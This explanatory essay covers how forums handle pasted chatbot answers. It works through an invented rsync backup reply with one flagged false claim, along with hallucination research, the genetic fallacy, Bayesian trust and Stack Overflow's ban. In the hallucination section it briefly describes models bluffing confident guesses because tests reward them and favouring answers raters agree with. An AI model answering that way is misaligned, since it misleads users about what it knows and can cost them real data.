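# Machine-written replies on forums: whether to judge them by source or content, and who should verify them

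## How the dispute arose and the ideas it turns on

Since late 2022, members of internet forums have pasted in answers from ChatGPT and similar systems, and other members have argued about what to do with them. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to generate replies to prompts. A machine-written reply is a forum reply whose wording comes mostly from an LLM, whoever posts it. The argument is about provenance, meaning who or what produced a text and how. Some members dismiss a reply on provenance alone, and others think that only its content should count.

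An invented case will help. A member of a computing forum posts a backup script and asks why it deletes files. Every night the script copies a folder from an external drive to a backup disk, using a common copying program called rsync. A second member, the poster, puts the question to ChatGPT and pastes in the answer without comment. It contains ten factual claims:

1. The `--delete` option in the script removes from the backup any file that is no longer in the source folder.
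2. Without that option, rsync leaves such files in the backup.
3. The script's other option, `-a`, does not switch deletion on.
4. A slash at the end of the source path makes rsync copy the folder's contents and not the folder itself.
5. `--dry-run` rehearses the job without changing any file.
6. `--max-delete` limits how many files one run can delete.
7. `--backup` with `--backup-dir` moves files to another folder instead of erasing them.
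8. `--exclude` normally protects matching files in the backup from deletion.
9. If the external drive is unplugged, the source folder can look empty to the script.
10. When the source folder is empty, rsync deletes nothing.

The first nine claims are true. The last is false, but nobody in the thread knows that yet. If the source folder is empty and `--delete` is on, rsync empties the backup. An asker who believes otherwise may leave the script running with the drive unplugged and lose the whole backup. A third member, the sceptic, replies only "that's ChatGPT".

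Forums began debating machine-written replies almost as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT posts within days, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content*. On the forum of the Python programming language, the member who opened *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* complained of text "emulating the form of a good answer without necessarily having the substance", and asked whether to ban it, judge it case by case or do something in between. One reply compared such text to environmental pollution, and another called only for disclosure. Frabjous raised the matter on Physics Forums a month after ChatGPT's release, and members were soon debating whether to delete a chatbot's answer that was true and easy to verify. The discussion site LessWrong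 revised its rules again in 2026, and its announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, raises the question of why readers care whether a text came from an LLM at all.

### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it uses the question and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, and the program selects one and adds it to the text. The model learns to compute these probabilities in training. It first learns the patterns of a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. The developer then adjusts it to give more useful answers, which is called post-training. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank alternative replies, built a scoring model from their rankings and tuned the system towards replies that scored well. OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes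 wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". One reason it gave was that this stage of training had no source of truth to check against.

Forum members often put the errors down to the word-by-word method. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, disagree, pointing out that people also produce one word at a time. They trace the errors to the fitting of a model to the distribution of language, and show that some would appear even if every training text were true. Their argument compares two tasks: writing a valid statement, and sorting statements into valid and invalid. A model that writes well must in effect have done the sorting, because it has to favour valid statements over all the invalid ones it could have written. Under their assumptions the two error rates are linked:

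error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

Sorting correct text from errors is easy when the facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, but nearly impossible when they don't, as with strangers' birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

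A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know". Models often guess instead, which Kalai and colleagues blame partly on the tests that developers use. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for each error. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average, *p* − (1−*p*)*t*/(1−*t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, each error loses nine points, so bluffing lowers the average score. Human ratings can also push models in a bad direction, because raters prefer replies that agree with them, according to evidence cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). The same review notes that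 larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, but a reply pasted into a forum may not show them.

In the backup case, the first claim, about what `--delete` does, repeats something that manuals and tutorials often explain. What rsync does with an empty source folder comes up less often, and the false claim about it resembles a true one, since rsync does hold back deletions after an error in reading the source. A reader who knows rsync might catch the error, but the wording doesn't reveal it, because both claims are stated with the same confidence.

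In late 2022, ChatGPT worked from its trained model alone. In the thread that Frabjous started, one member doubted that it could cite anything, because its answers did not come from a small set of specific sources. Many later systems search the web first, add passages from the pages they find to the prompt, and generate an answer with links. On the Straight Dope message board, in the thread *Request*, one member recommended such a tool because it let people click through and judge the pages for themselves, while another warned that the citations often did not match the text. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces false answers, but add that a system still has reason to guess when its search finds nothing useful, and that search may not help with a miscalculation. How often the answers are right today has to be measured. The complaint that a chatbot has no sources to show is about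 the early systems, but it still applies to the backup case if the poster copied the text without the links.

### Reading, believing and removing

The sceptic's remark could be a reason not to read the reply, not to believe it, or to ask a moderator to delete it. People in these threads shift between these uses of it, which is much of why the arguments become heated.

Someone deciding whether to read a reply does not yet know what it contains, and has to go by signs that are quick to check, such as its length, its style and the poster's name. Whether a machine wrote it can be a fair sign at this point, even if many machine-written replies are good, because a reader who skips one loses little and has plenty else to read. A sceptic who skips the reply has not yet made any claim about rsync. midtermist12, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, had written an AI-assisted post that drew more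 comment on the AI than on the argument. In *midtermist12's quick takes*, midtermist12 conceded that a reader who thinks an AI style is a good proxy for rubbish may reasonably stop there.

A reader can believe each claim in a reply to a different degree. The asker might be nearly sure about `--delete` and undecided about the empty folder. midtermist12 held that once people have read a text, marking it down for the process behind it is "pure prejudice". Another member answered with two comparisons. An essay set in Comic Sans may look unserious, but a careful reading "screens off" the font, a statistical term meaning that once you have read the essay, the font adds no information about its quality. If a researcher is known to have faked data, however, that record remains a reason to doubt their paper even after a careful reading, which may not expose an invented number. Machine-written replies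 can resemble either case. The asker can try `--dry-run` on a folder of junk files, see that nothing changes, and then disregard who wrote the advice. Merely reading the claim about the empty folder leaves much more doubt about whether it is true.

A moderator who removes a reply decides for everyone, and may do so for reasons other than whether the reply is true. In *Stance on AI assistants to write responses to identifications?*, a member of the iNaturalist forum reasoned that people who wanted a machine's answer would not have asked on a forum. That would be a reason to delete the backup reply even if all ten claims were true. A moderator might also leave up a reply that nobody should rely on, perhaps with a label. midtermist12 groups moderation with evaluation, comparing them to criminal justice, where police may use statistics to decide where to look but a judge may not lower the standard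 of proof because of them. A respondent rejected the comparison because wrongly dismissing a decent post does far less harm than wrongly convicting a person. The two disagree about how much harm a mistake does, and could still disagree even if they agreed exactly on how reliable the text was.

So a busy member can skip the backup reply because of its source, the asker can believe most of it after testing it, and a moderator can delete it under a forum rule, all without contradicting each other.

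### The genetic fallacy, testimony and two burdens

People who object to "that's ChatGPT" often call it a genetic fallacy, which means treating a claim as false, or an argument as bad, merely because of its origin. "ChatGPT wrote that rsync's `--delete` option removes files, so it does not" would be a genetic fallacy, because whether the option removes files depends on how rsync works. An ad hominem argument is similar but relies on a fault in the arguer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of rejecting Thompson's plan for some wetlands because Thompson was arrested for hunting without a licence, when the plan may be a very good one. Klement (2002) points out in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that logic textbooks disagree about whether praise for a source can also be a genetic fallacy. If it can, "ChatGPT wrote it, so it must be right" may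 be one too. The remark "that's ChatGPT" contains no inference, so whether it amounts to a fallacy depends on what the sceptic meant by it.

Testimony is telling others that something is so, as a reason for them to believe it. If a fourth member wrote "I ran this with the drive unplugged and lost my backup", that would be testimony, and the asker would have reason to listen without repeating the experiment. Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two camps. One requires positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. The other, a form of default trust, grants a presumptive right to believe the speaker unless there is an undefeated reason for doubt. On either view, "that's ChatGPT" can weaken the asker's entitlement to believe the reply, by undercutting the grounds for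 thinking the writer competent or by supplying a reason for doubt. It is less clear whether the pasted text is anyone's testimony, because the poster showed it to the asker without saying "I believe this".

The burden of proof is the duty to support one's claim when others dispute it. Someone who claims that rsync deletes nothing when the source is empty must give a reason, such as a passage in the manual. Critics have the same duty. If the sceptic went further and wrote "that's wrong", they would have to show an error, and if the poster denied using ChatGPT, the sceptic would also have to support the accusation of using it.

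The burden of verification is the duty to check a claim before expecting others to rely on it or answer it. It arises before anyone has disputed the claim. The poster could have compared the ten claims with the rsync manual. If the poster did not, the work passes to the asker, or to every reader separately. A participant in *What is this forums position on generated text when posted into threads?*, on the forum of the e Foundation, called this a "reversal of responsibility" and added that checking a long generated answer is different from checking a short paragraph. A poster can meet one of the two burdens without meeting the other. In the Straight Dope thread *Request*, a member said they had confirmed an AI-generated summary on two legal websites before pasting it in to save time. Another member replied that the post should have cited the legal sites, because nobody can tell where an AI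 summary got its information, and a third advised citing the best source available instead of an intermediary.

### Why "unreliable" is weaker than "false"

Even if ChatGPT is an unreliable source, as the sceptic may have meant, it does not follow that any of the ten claims is false, or even less likely than it was before the reply appeared. Klement illustrates this with the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. The toy is useless as a source, yet it is right half the time. Arguing that a claim is false because of its source requires an "anti-reliable" source, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, and such sources are rare.

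For example, suppose an asker thinks it 50% likely that rsync deletes nothing when the source directory is empty, then reads a reply asserting it. If the reply's source is right nine times in ten on such yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true, the asker should move to 90%. A source that is right half the time should leave the asker at 50%, and only one that is usually wrong should lower the figure. With more than two possible answers, a random source will mostly be wrong, but its answer still shouldn't change the asker's estimate. A birthday picked at random has about one chance in 365 of being correct, the same as that date had before it was picked.

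Learning that a reply's source is unreliable therefore removes a reason to believe the reply, but gives no reason to think it false. That can still be enough to act on. An asker with only one copy of some family photographs should not run the script on the basis of an eight-ball's answer, even if they don't think the answer is wrong.

### Four positions

Four positions recur in the dispute.

- Judge the reply by its content: once somebody has read it, what it contains should settle how far to believe it and whether it stays up, whoever or whatever wrote it.
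- Protect the volunteers: LLMs make plausible but unreliable text so cheap to post that a forum may turn away the whole class without examining each reply.
- Require a person who answers for it: on the view that TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, defends, a reply should come from someone who stakes a reputation on it and can take follow-up questions.
- Trust what is usually right: by analogy with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, a reader may rely on a source with a good enough record without checking it claim by claim.

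## The case for judging a reply by its content

The argument for ignoring who wrote a reply has three premises:

1. Whether a claim is true does not depend on who or what wrote it.
2. A reader can assess a reply from its text.
3. Once a reader has assessed it, its source tells them nothing more.

If all three hold, nobody who has read a reply should count its source against it.

On a computing forum, whether a claim is true almost never depends on who wrote it, unless the claim is about the writer. If the backup reply had included the sentence "I tried this at home last week" and ChatGPT had merely generated it, the sentence would have been false.

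It is harder to show that a reader can assess a reply from its text. A comment under *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), the Effective Altruism Forum's rules on machine-written posts, argues that food packets need a list of ingredients because shoppers can't see what is in the food, whereas readers can see exactly what is in a piece of writing and can judge it without knowing how it was produced. This is true of faults that show in the text, such as padding, a contradiction or a missing step in an argument. But the asker can't tell from the text whether the claim that rsync deletes nothing when the source folder is empty is true, because that depends on how the program works.

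### When origin counts as evidence

In October 2025 a member of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, wrote a post called *Dismissing something just because is AI generated is not critical thinking*, which complained of bias against AI text. The member granted that a lot of AI text is lazy and boring, but thought this was a reason for readers to pay more attention to its meaning, since AI can make faulty arguments persuasive. Another member, JohnFen, agreed that dismissing such text isn't critical thinking and called the practice a heuristic, a rough rule that saves effort.

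Whether the rough rule is a genetic fallacy depends on what else the reader knows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, begins *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) by asking how it can be a mistake to judge a belief by its origin, since a belief's causes seem to determine how far to trust it. People trust the chess computer Deep Blue's moves because they understand how its code searches through possible games, although they could never do the search themselves. But the chemist Kekulé first saw benzene's ring structure in a dream, and nobody doubts the structure for that reason.

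Yudkowsky answers that the original cause of a belief is different from everything now known for and against it. The origin deserves attention when little else is known. But experiments have since settled the structure of benzene so thoroughly that it wouldn't matter if Kekulé had got the idea from a fraudulent medium. An appeal to origin becomes a fallacy when other justifications exist and the speaker still treats the origin as settling the issue. Yudkowsky calls the legitimate kind of appeal "the genetic heuristic", a name Hal Finney suggested.

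By this test, "that's ChatGPT" is a fair comment on the bare claim about the empty folder, since nobody in the thread has offered any other reason to believe it. If the poster had pasted in the relevant passage of the rsync manual, or the log of a trial run, the sceptic would commit the fallacy by treating the same comment as settling the question. *The Genetic Fallacy* ends with the rule of thumb that technical arguments, where they exist, take priority over speculation about the people who make them.

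The essay also has advice for someone who learns too late that a source was poor. An asker might take the backup reply for the poster's own knowledge, believe all ten claims, and find out the next day that ChatGPT wrote them. Yudkowsky would have the asker doubt all ten again, without rejecting any outright. If the asker then ends up believing all ten, that result should also raise suspicion, because people easily find support for ideas they already hold. The suspicion would be justified here, since one of the ten claims is false.

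### Fairness to the people who post

Judging by content is also supposed to be fairer to posters. On the Effective Altruism Forum, midtermist12 complained that suspicion of AI had led readers to demand comprehensive counterarguments in a post that was only meant to provoke thought, and to criticise its tone. midtermist12 called this an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning that readers held the post to a standard that nobody applies to similar ones. midtermist12 had produced the post over many rounds with an AI, choosing at every step what to keep or cut, and said that a full-time job would otherwise have left no time to write it.

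Others may conclude that they should not post. midtermist12 mentioned experts who need help structuring an argument, people with good ideas whose first language is not English, and parents with half an hour to spare. In the February 2026 thread *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?*, Michael St Jules similarly listed people who lack confidence in their written English and people who would otherwise not post. The economist Johan Fourie predicts that easier drafting will bring the largest immediate gains to those who find English prose hardest to write, above all researchers writing in a second language. In *Writing Is Not Thinking* (2026), Fourie discloses using several AI systems to draft and revise the paper and to derive its mathematics. Fourie then checked the cited claims against their sources, verified the formal results analytically and numerically, and took responsibility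 for any errors. A reader who judged the paper only by its use of AI would overlook those checks.

Not everyone thinks AI helps non-native speakers. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's policy, a member, David T, said they would rather read a non-native speaker's own thoughts with a few grammar errors than the same thoughts mixed with vaguely similar ideas that belong to nobody. Some forums try to accommodate such writers. Tremlett and Francis (2026), who wrote the policy, recommend letting an LLM correct a draft's grammar, and also accept an LLM's redraft if a note at the top explains it. The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *On the Use of AI in Comments*, asks commenters to disclose AI translation or editing and name the tool.

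Stricter rules can remove arguments that no machine helped write. According to the essay *Reddit* (2026), the moderators of Reddit's r/philosophy forum took down an article that had drawn 25 comments and banned the person who posted it, citing a rule against AI-created or AI-assisted content. The poster said that a human wrote every word of the article and that AI had only helped make the picture.

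Brad West, another member of the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a rule about who drafted the words restricts the wrong thing. It allows someone to accept an AI's mistaken research and write it up by hand, but it forbids a post by someone who checked the research and reasoning and worked through many drafts with an AI. West's point matters for accuracy as well as fairness. If an administrator who has used rsync for twenty years had an LLM translate a reply from Portuguese, it would count as machine-written, just as the pasted backup reply does, but its claims would come from someone who knows the program. A reader deciding how far to trust a reply should therefore ask where its claims came from and who checked them, and treat the wording only as a clue.

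Dawn Drescher compared AI drafting to ghostwriting. Busy senior researchers sometimes talk a subject through with junior colleagues, who then write it up, and Drescher saw no reason to treat an AI ghostwriter differently. In that example, however, the junior colleague understands the subject well and the ideas come from the senior one. The administrator's translated reply fits that description. The poster in the backup case neither supplied the ideas nor checked the reply, so doubting it is hardly unfair to that poster.

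### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

Much of the reaction to midtermist12 concerned how readers choose what to read. A member called titotal pointed out that a long, well-structured text used to be a sign that the writer knew something about the subject and had put in some effort, but now it might come from a ten-word prompt. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, added that readers are practised at spotting bad human writing by its incoherence, poor spelling and awkward flow. AI removes these signs without improving the ideas nearly as much, so readers take longer to recognise bad machine-written text. Nanda concluded that it is rational for readers to hold machine-written text to a higher standard or give up on it.

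midtermist12, who had no quarrel with readers who stop there, objected to what they do if they carry on. One example was a reader who finds similar flaws in two texts, and treats them as minor in the one that seems human and as serious in the one that seems machine-written.

Whether this is prejudice, as midtermist12 held, depends on what readers can infer from the flaw. A missing step weakens an argument equally, whoever left it out, but readers also use visible flaws to guess at hidden ones. The member who made the Comic Sans comparison argued that when an intelligent, well-meaning person leaves a gap in an argument, a reader may assume they considered it and decided it wasn't worth the space. That assumption is much more likely to be wrong with an AI-assisted text.

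This was one of three reasons the member gave for likening AI authorship to a record of faked data rather than to a silly font. Another was that AI systems make things up more often than the member was comfortable with. The third was that AI may argue more persuasively than most people from the same evidence. If so, readers should give an AI's argument somewhat less weight than they feel inclined to, because part of its persuasiveness comes from skill in presentation. The member was not hostile to AI in general, and had recently been banned from r/philosophy for linking to a post with an AI-made image and a labelled AI summary.

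midtermist12 replied that doubting the researcher was also prejudice, "albeit perhaps appropriately so", and called these the strongest points yet on the subject. But midtermist12 still saw a strong case for giving a text that is compelling on its merits much the same scrutiny whether or not it shows signs of AI. By this stage the two were close on the substance. If prejudice can be appropriate, calling something prejudice no longer shows that it is wrong.

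They might also have had different kinds of reading in mind. A comment on LessWrong's *A thoughtful defense of AI writing* separates reading to learn an idea from reading to judge its author, as an employer does with a cover letter. An AI-written explanation can help someone learn the idea, but someone judging the author would think less of them on discovering that AI wrote it. The asker in the backup case wants to learn about rsync, not to assess the poster, which favours midtermist12's view. But a reader who wants to learn still needs to know how likely the explanation is to be true.

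midtermist12's comparison of readers to judges led to a sharper disagreement. It was Nanda who replied that wrongly dismissing a decent post does little harm. Nanda added that courts presume innocence partly because governments may persecute their citizens, and that the presumption would not survive on the internet, where strangers can cheaply create new identities and new claims. midtermist12 responded that Nanda had ignored the distinction between choosing what to read and evaluating it.

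The analogy confuses how sure a judge must be with what evidence the judge may consider. An asker with only one copy of some photographs might want to be 95% sure of any advice before acting on it, whoever wrote it. That standard is the same for everyone, as midtermist12 wanted, but the source can still affect whether the asker becomes that sure. Courts exclude some relevant evidence to protect defendants, but a claim about rsync needs no such protection. The poster might need it if other members accuse them of passing off a machine's work as their own.

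A moderator who was drafting the forum's new rules joined the thread and agreed with midtermist12 that if a post is good and its ideas are valuable, it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. The moderator added that many AI-written posts would be better as the bullet points that went into the prompt, and that midtermist12's complaint would have been better shorter. Both criticisms are about content, and a reader could make them without knowing that an AI was involved. The policy that Tremlett and Francis published in May 2026 allows machine-written posts but gives low-quality ones less visibility. Since a revision in July, it has relied on automatic labels to help readers decide what to open.

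### What reading can screen off

midtermist12's rule about evaluation needs the third premise, that a reader who has assessed a reply learns nothing more from its source. Yudkowsky set out the reasoning for a premise of this kind in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a teenage delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving any reasons. A listener called Arthur sensibly thinks Barry's claim 90% likely and Charles's 10%. Then both present full technical cases, equally good, and Arthur looks up the references and finds that they check out. Barry now has at best a minor advantage.

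Yudkowsky explains the change with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When it is running, the pavement is 90% likely to be slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%, but someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. The sprinkler screens off the night. In the same way, if experts believe a claim only because of the arguments for it, a listener who fully knows the arguments learns nothing from the experts' belief:

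P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

In the essay, this holds only if Arthur knows enough to follow the technical arguments, which would otherwise be "just impressive noises". Even then, authority still counts a little, because an expert is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and because judging a step in an argument can take decades of experience. Yudkowsky would believe a statement about probability theory slightly more if the physicist E. T. Jaynes made it than if he made it himself. But because "algebra trumps authority", he was also able to find a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

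Someone who reads a forum reply without testing it is in a weaker position than Arthur, because they know only how good the reply looks. The source affects how likely the reply was to be right in the first place, and it may also affect how convincing a wrong reply looks. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that human answers on a forum are right 80% of the time and machine answers 50%. A reader looks over each answer, and this inspection passes 90% of the right answers from either source. It also passes 30% of the wrong human answers and 60% of the wrong machine ones. For 1,000 answers of each kind, the results are as follows:

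| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 500 |
| Right answers that pass | 720 | 450 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 500 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 60 | 300 |
| Share of passing answers that are right | 720 / 780 ≈ 92% | 450 / 750 = 60% |

Both kinds of answer have passed the same inspection by the same reader, and the reader should still trust the human ones far more. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result in terms of odds:

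odds after passing = odds before reading × (pass rate of right answers ÷ pass rate of wrong answers)

The odds for human answers start at 4 to 1, and passing triples them to 12 to 1. The odds for machine answers start at 1 to 1, and passing raises them only to 1.5 to 1.

The gap arises because machine answers are right less often and their errors are harder to catch. If wrong machine answers were as easy to catch as wrong human ones, 75% of the machine answers that passed would be right. If machine answers were right 80% of the time but their errors stayed hard to catch, the figure would be about 86%. Both figures are below 92%, so a reader has reason to care about the source even if only one of the two assumptions is true.

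The assumption that machine errors are harder to catch rests on Nanda's point about missing warning signs. *When fluency is free*, a LessWrong discussion, makes the related point that fluent writing used to be weak evidence that somebody had spent time trying to understand the subject, and no longer is. The assumption that machine answers are right only half the time could easily be too harsh. A comment on *Don't let LLMs write for you* argues that readers' low opinion of LLM writing tends to confirm itself, because they notice the bad examples with familiar mannerisms and take the good ones for human work.

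With different numbers, a machine source would be a reason to trust an answer. If machine answers were right 95% of the time before inspection, about 97% of those that passed would be right, a higher share than for human answers, even though machine errors would still be twice as likely as human errors to pass. The two kinds of answer would be equally trustworthy after inspection if machine answers were right about 89% of the time beforehand. A sceptic who relies on this calculation therefore has to accept that a machine source could one day count in an answer's favour, if it doesn't already.

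Better checking narrows the gap whatever the starting figures. If the reader tested answers so carefully that only 1% of the wrong ones from either source passed, 99.7% of the passing human answers would be right, and 98.9% of the machine ones. If no wrong answer could pass, both figures would be 100%, and knowing the source would add nothing. The third premise therefore holds when verification is complete, but after an ordinary reading the source is still some evidence of whether an answer is right. Asking what the reader did to check a pasted reply could narrow many disputes about it.

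### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics now has examples of complete, or nearly complete, verification. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof as a kind of computer program. A small piece of software called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and what comes before, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident its style is.

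In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether any choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition can be satisfied in three ways. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Faster methods than trying them all had long existed, but according to the hypothesis, the time any method needs in the worst case must still grow exponentially with *n*. Researchers had relied on this hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard.

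A computer scientist would have had good reason to ignore a chatbot that announced on a forum, without proof, that the hypothesis was false. But this refutation came with a Lean proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and within days other researchers had posted simpler proofs. Someone who distrusts OpenAI, or AI in general, can run the Lean proof through Lean's kernel on their own computer. Once it passes, the fact that an AI found it gives them no further reason for doubt.

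The kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as written, so somebody still has to read the formal statement and its definitions to make sure it is the intended theorem. They also have to check that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, which Lean can list. This is usually far less work than following the whole proof. Users also have to trust the kernel, and they do so because they understand how it works, which is the sort of reason Yudkowsky gave for trusting Deep Blue's moves. The origin of the check therefore still matters, but it is the same whether OpenAI's AI or a graduate student wrote the proof.

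Most forum advice has no kernel to check it, but the asker in the backup case can run a test that is almost as conclusive. They can make two scratch folders, leave the first empty, put some junk files in the second, and run the script's rsync command from the first to the second. The junk files disappear, so the asker knows that the tenth claim is false, and the result would be just as convincing if rsync's own developers had written the reply.

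## The case for rejecting machine-written replies because of their volume

The test with two scratch folders settles the claim about rsync, but somebody has to take the time to run it. An asker can do that for one reply, but the volunteers who look after a large forum may face hundreds a day. The argument from volume is that they can't check so much text and shouldn't have to try. Stack Overflow's moderators gave this as their main reason for banning ChatGPT's answers in December 2022.

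### Stack Overflow's reasoning

Stack Overflow relies on volunteers to vote on answers, edit them and remove bad ones. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out, the site's moderators temporarily banned answers made with it. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes their explanation that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". The site had coped with wrong answers from people, and the moderators explained how ChatGPT's were different in a paragraph that Willison (2022), a programmer, copied to a blog the next day. ChatGPT's answers "typically look like they might be good", and they were very easy to produce. Many of the people posting them lacked the expertise or the willingness to check them first. Reviewers often had to read closely and know something about the subject to discover that an answer was bad. Thousands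 of answers had arrived, and they had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure".

The argument depends on all of these facts. If the wrong answers had looked wrong, reviewers could have deleted them at a glance. If the posters had checked them, fewer wrong ones would have arrived, and if each had taken an hour to write, there wouldn't have been thousands. If any reader could have spotted the errors, votes would have pushed the bad answers down the page. The member who opened *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* on the Python forum also mentioned the need for expertise, and worried that people and bots might post such answers to build up trusted accounts and later use those accounts for spam.

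The ban covered good answers as well as bad ones. The moderators said they would impose sanctions on anyone they believed to have used ChatGPT, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* noted that they didn't specify the sanctions. The moderators were this strict because, as they wrote in a statement quoted in Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*, "we need the volume of these posts to reduce". An exception for acceptable answers would have defeated that aim, because a knowledgeable reviewer would have had to read every answer closely to find the ones that qualified. Someone whose pasted answer is removed can also paste another a minute later, and Abidi, in *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT*, says the site had to deal with individual users as well as their posts.

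There is also a case for penalising the practice whatever its result. The poster in the backup case did not check the ten claims. If the tenth had been true, the reply would have been entirely correct, but the poster would have behaved no better. Speeding drivers are likewise fined whether or not anybody gets hurt. The comparison is less fair to someone who tested every claim before posting, and the ban covered such people too. Reviewers can't tell from the text that a poster has checked it, but a poster who did may reasonably feel punished for other people's carelessness.

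The ban was originally described as temporary, but it lasted. In 2023 the company told moderators not to act merely because a post seemed machine-written, according to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, but a ban was in place when DevClass later published *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. The site's help page, as DevClass describes it, calls AI content "unsuitable for use on Stack Overflow" because readers expect human authors and because AI can't reliably cite sources. It adds that anyone who wanted an AI's answer may already have got one elsewhere. These reasons would apply even to a single machine-written answer, so the later case for the ban depends much less on volume than the original did.

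### A backlog in numbers

Reviewers can quickly fall behind when members post generated answers. Suppose a forum's reviewers have 20 hours a week between them and need 10 minutes to check each answer, so they can check 120 a week. They keep up while members write 100 answers a week. If members also start pasting in 1,000 generated answers a week, the total rises to 1,100 and the backlog grows by 980 every week.

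Even if half of the generated answers are correct, the backlog grows just as fast, because reviewers have to check every answer to find out which ones are. Keeping up would take about 183 hours a week. If the reviewers pick answers at random instead, they get to about 11 of the 100 human answers each week, when they used to get to all of them.

The reviewers could instead check each answer faster. When 100 answers arrived, they could spend up to 12 minutes on each, but with 1,100 they have about 65 seconds. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) gives the general rule for scientific publishing: if researchers produce *k* times as many manuscripts and reviewing capacity stays the same, the average checking time for each falls to roughly 1/*k* of what it was. Here *k* is 11. In 65 seconds, a reviewer might notice that an answer rambles, but could hardly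 find out what rsync does with an empty folder.

If generating and pasting an answer takes a minute, posting the 1,000 answers takes about 17 hours in total, and reviewing them would take about 167. This ten-to-one ratio matches the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini's well-known 2013 remark that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Reviewers also have to spend time on correct answers, sometimes more than on incorrect ones. A reviewer who happens to start with the false claim about the empty folder can reject the backup reply at once, but if all ten claims were true, the reviewer would have to check all ten to be sure. Dismissing a reply with "That's ChatGPT" probably appeals to people largely because it takes only two seconds to type.

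Whether a ban would let these reviewers keep up depends on how fast they can recognise a machine-written answer. At ten seconds each, sorting 1,100 answers takes about three hours and leaves time to check 101, just enough for the human ones. At thirty seconds each, sorting takes more than nine hours and leaves time to check only 65, so the ban would have to work mainly by discouraging people from posting machine-written answers. Either way, the forum would lose 500 correct answers a week. That loss matters less if askers can get much the same answers from ChatGPT themselves, though people who search the forum later would also miss them.

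### Writing as a signal of effort

Reviewers could handle a large volume of answers better if they could tell at a glance which ones deserved their time. The signs of effort that titotal described, such as length and good structure, used to help somewhat. Martsinovich, in *It's rude to show AI output to people*, calls such evidence "proof-of-thought". For most of history "writing was more expensive than reading", so a reader could at least be sure that somebody had spent time on a text. Martsinovich compares readers today to the aliens in Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, who take human chatter for an attack because decoding it wastes their effort.

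In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) explain why effort was informative. They define a mental proof as an observable action that certifies an unobservable fact about somebody's mind, such as what they know or care about. One way it can work is through costly signalling, an idea from economics and biology. A signal is credible when sending it is worthwhile for people who have the quality it indicates but not for those faking it.

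Suppose the thanks and reputation from a good-looking answer about rsync are worth an hour's work. An administrator who knows rsync can write one in 15 minutes, but someone who doesn't would need three hours of reading first. Only the administrator gains by writing the answer, so readers can infer that whoever wrote it knows rsync. With ChatGPT, both can produce the answer in a minute, so readers can no longer tell whether the poster knows rsync.

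The signal fails here because writing a reply now takes as long for someone who knows rsync as for someone who doesn't. If AI had only halved both times, the person who doesn't know rsync would still need 90 minutes to earn a reward worth an hour, and wouldn't post. But the signal would be more fragile. If the forum raised the reward to two hours' worth, people who don't know rsync would start posting, though the same reward would have been too small to tempt them before AI. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the general point that even when a signal survives, easier thinking limits how much can safely depend on it.

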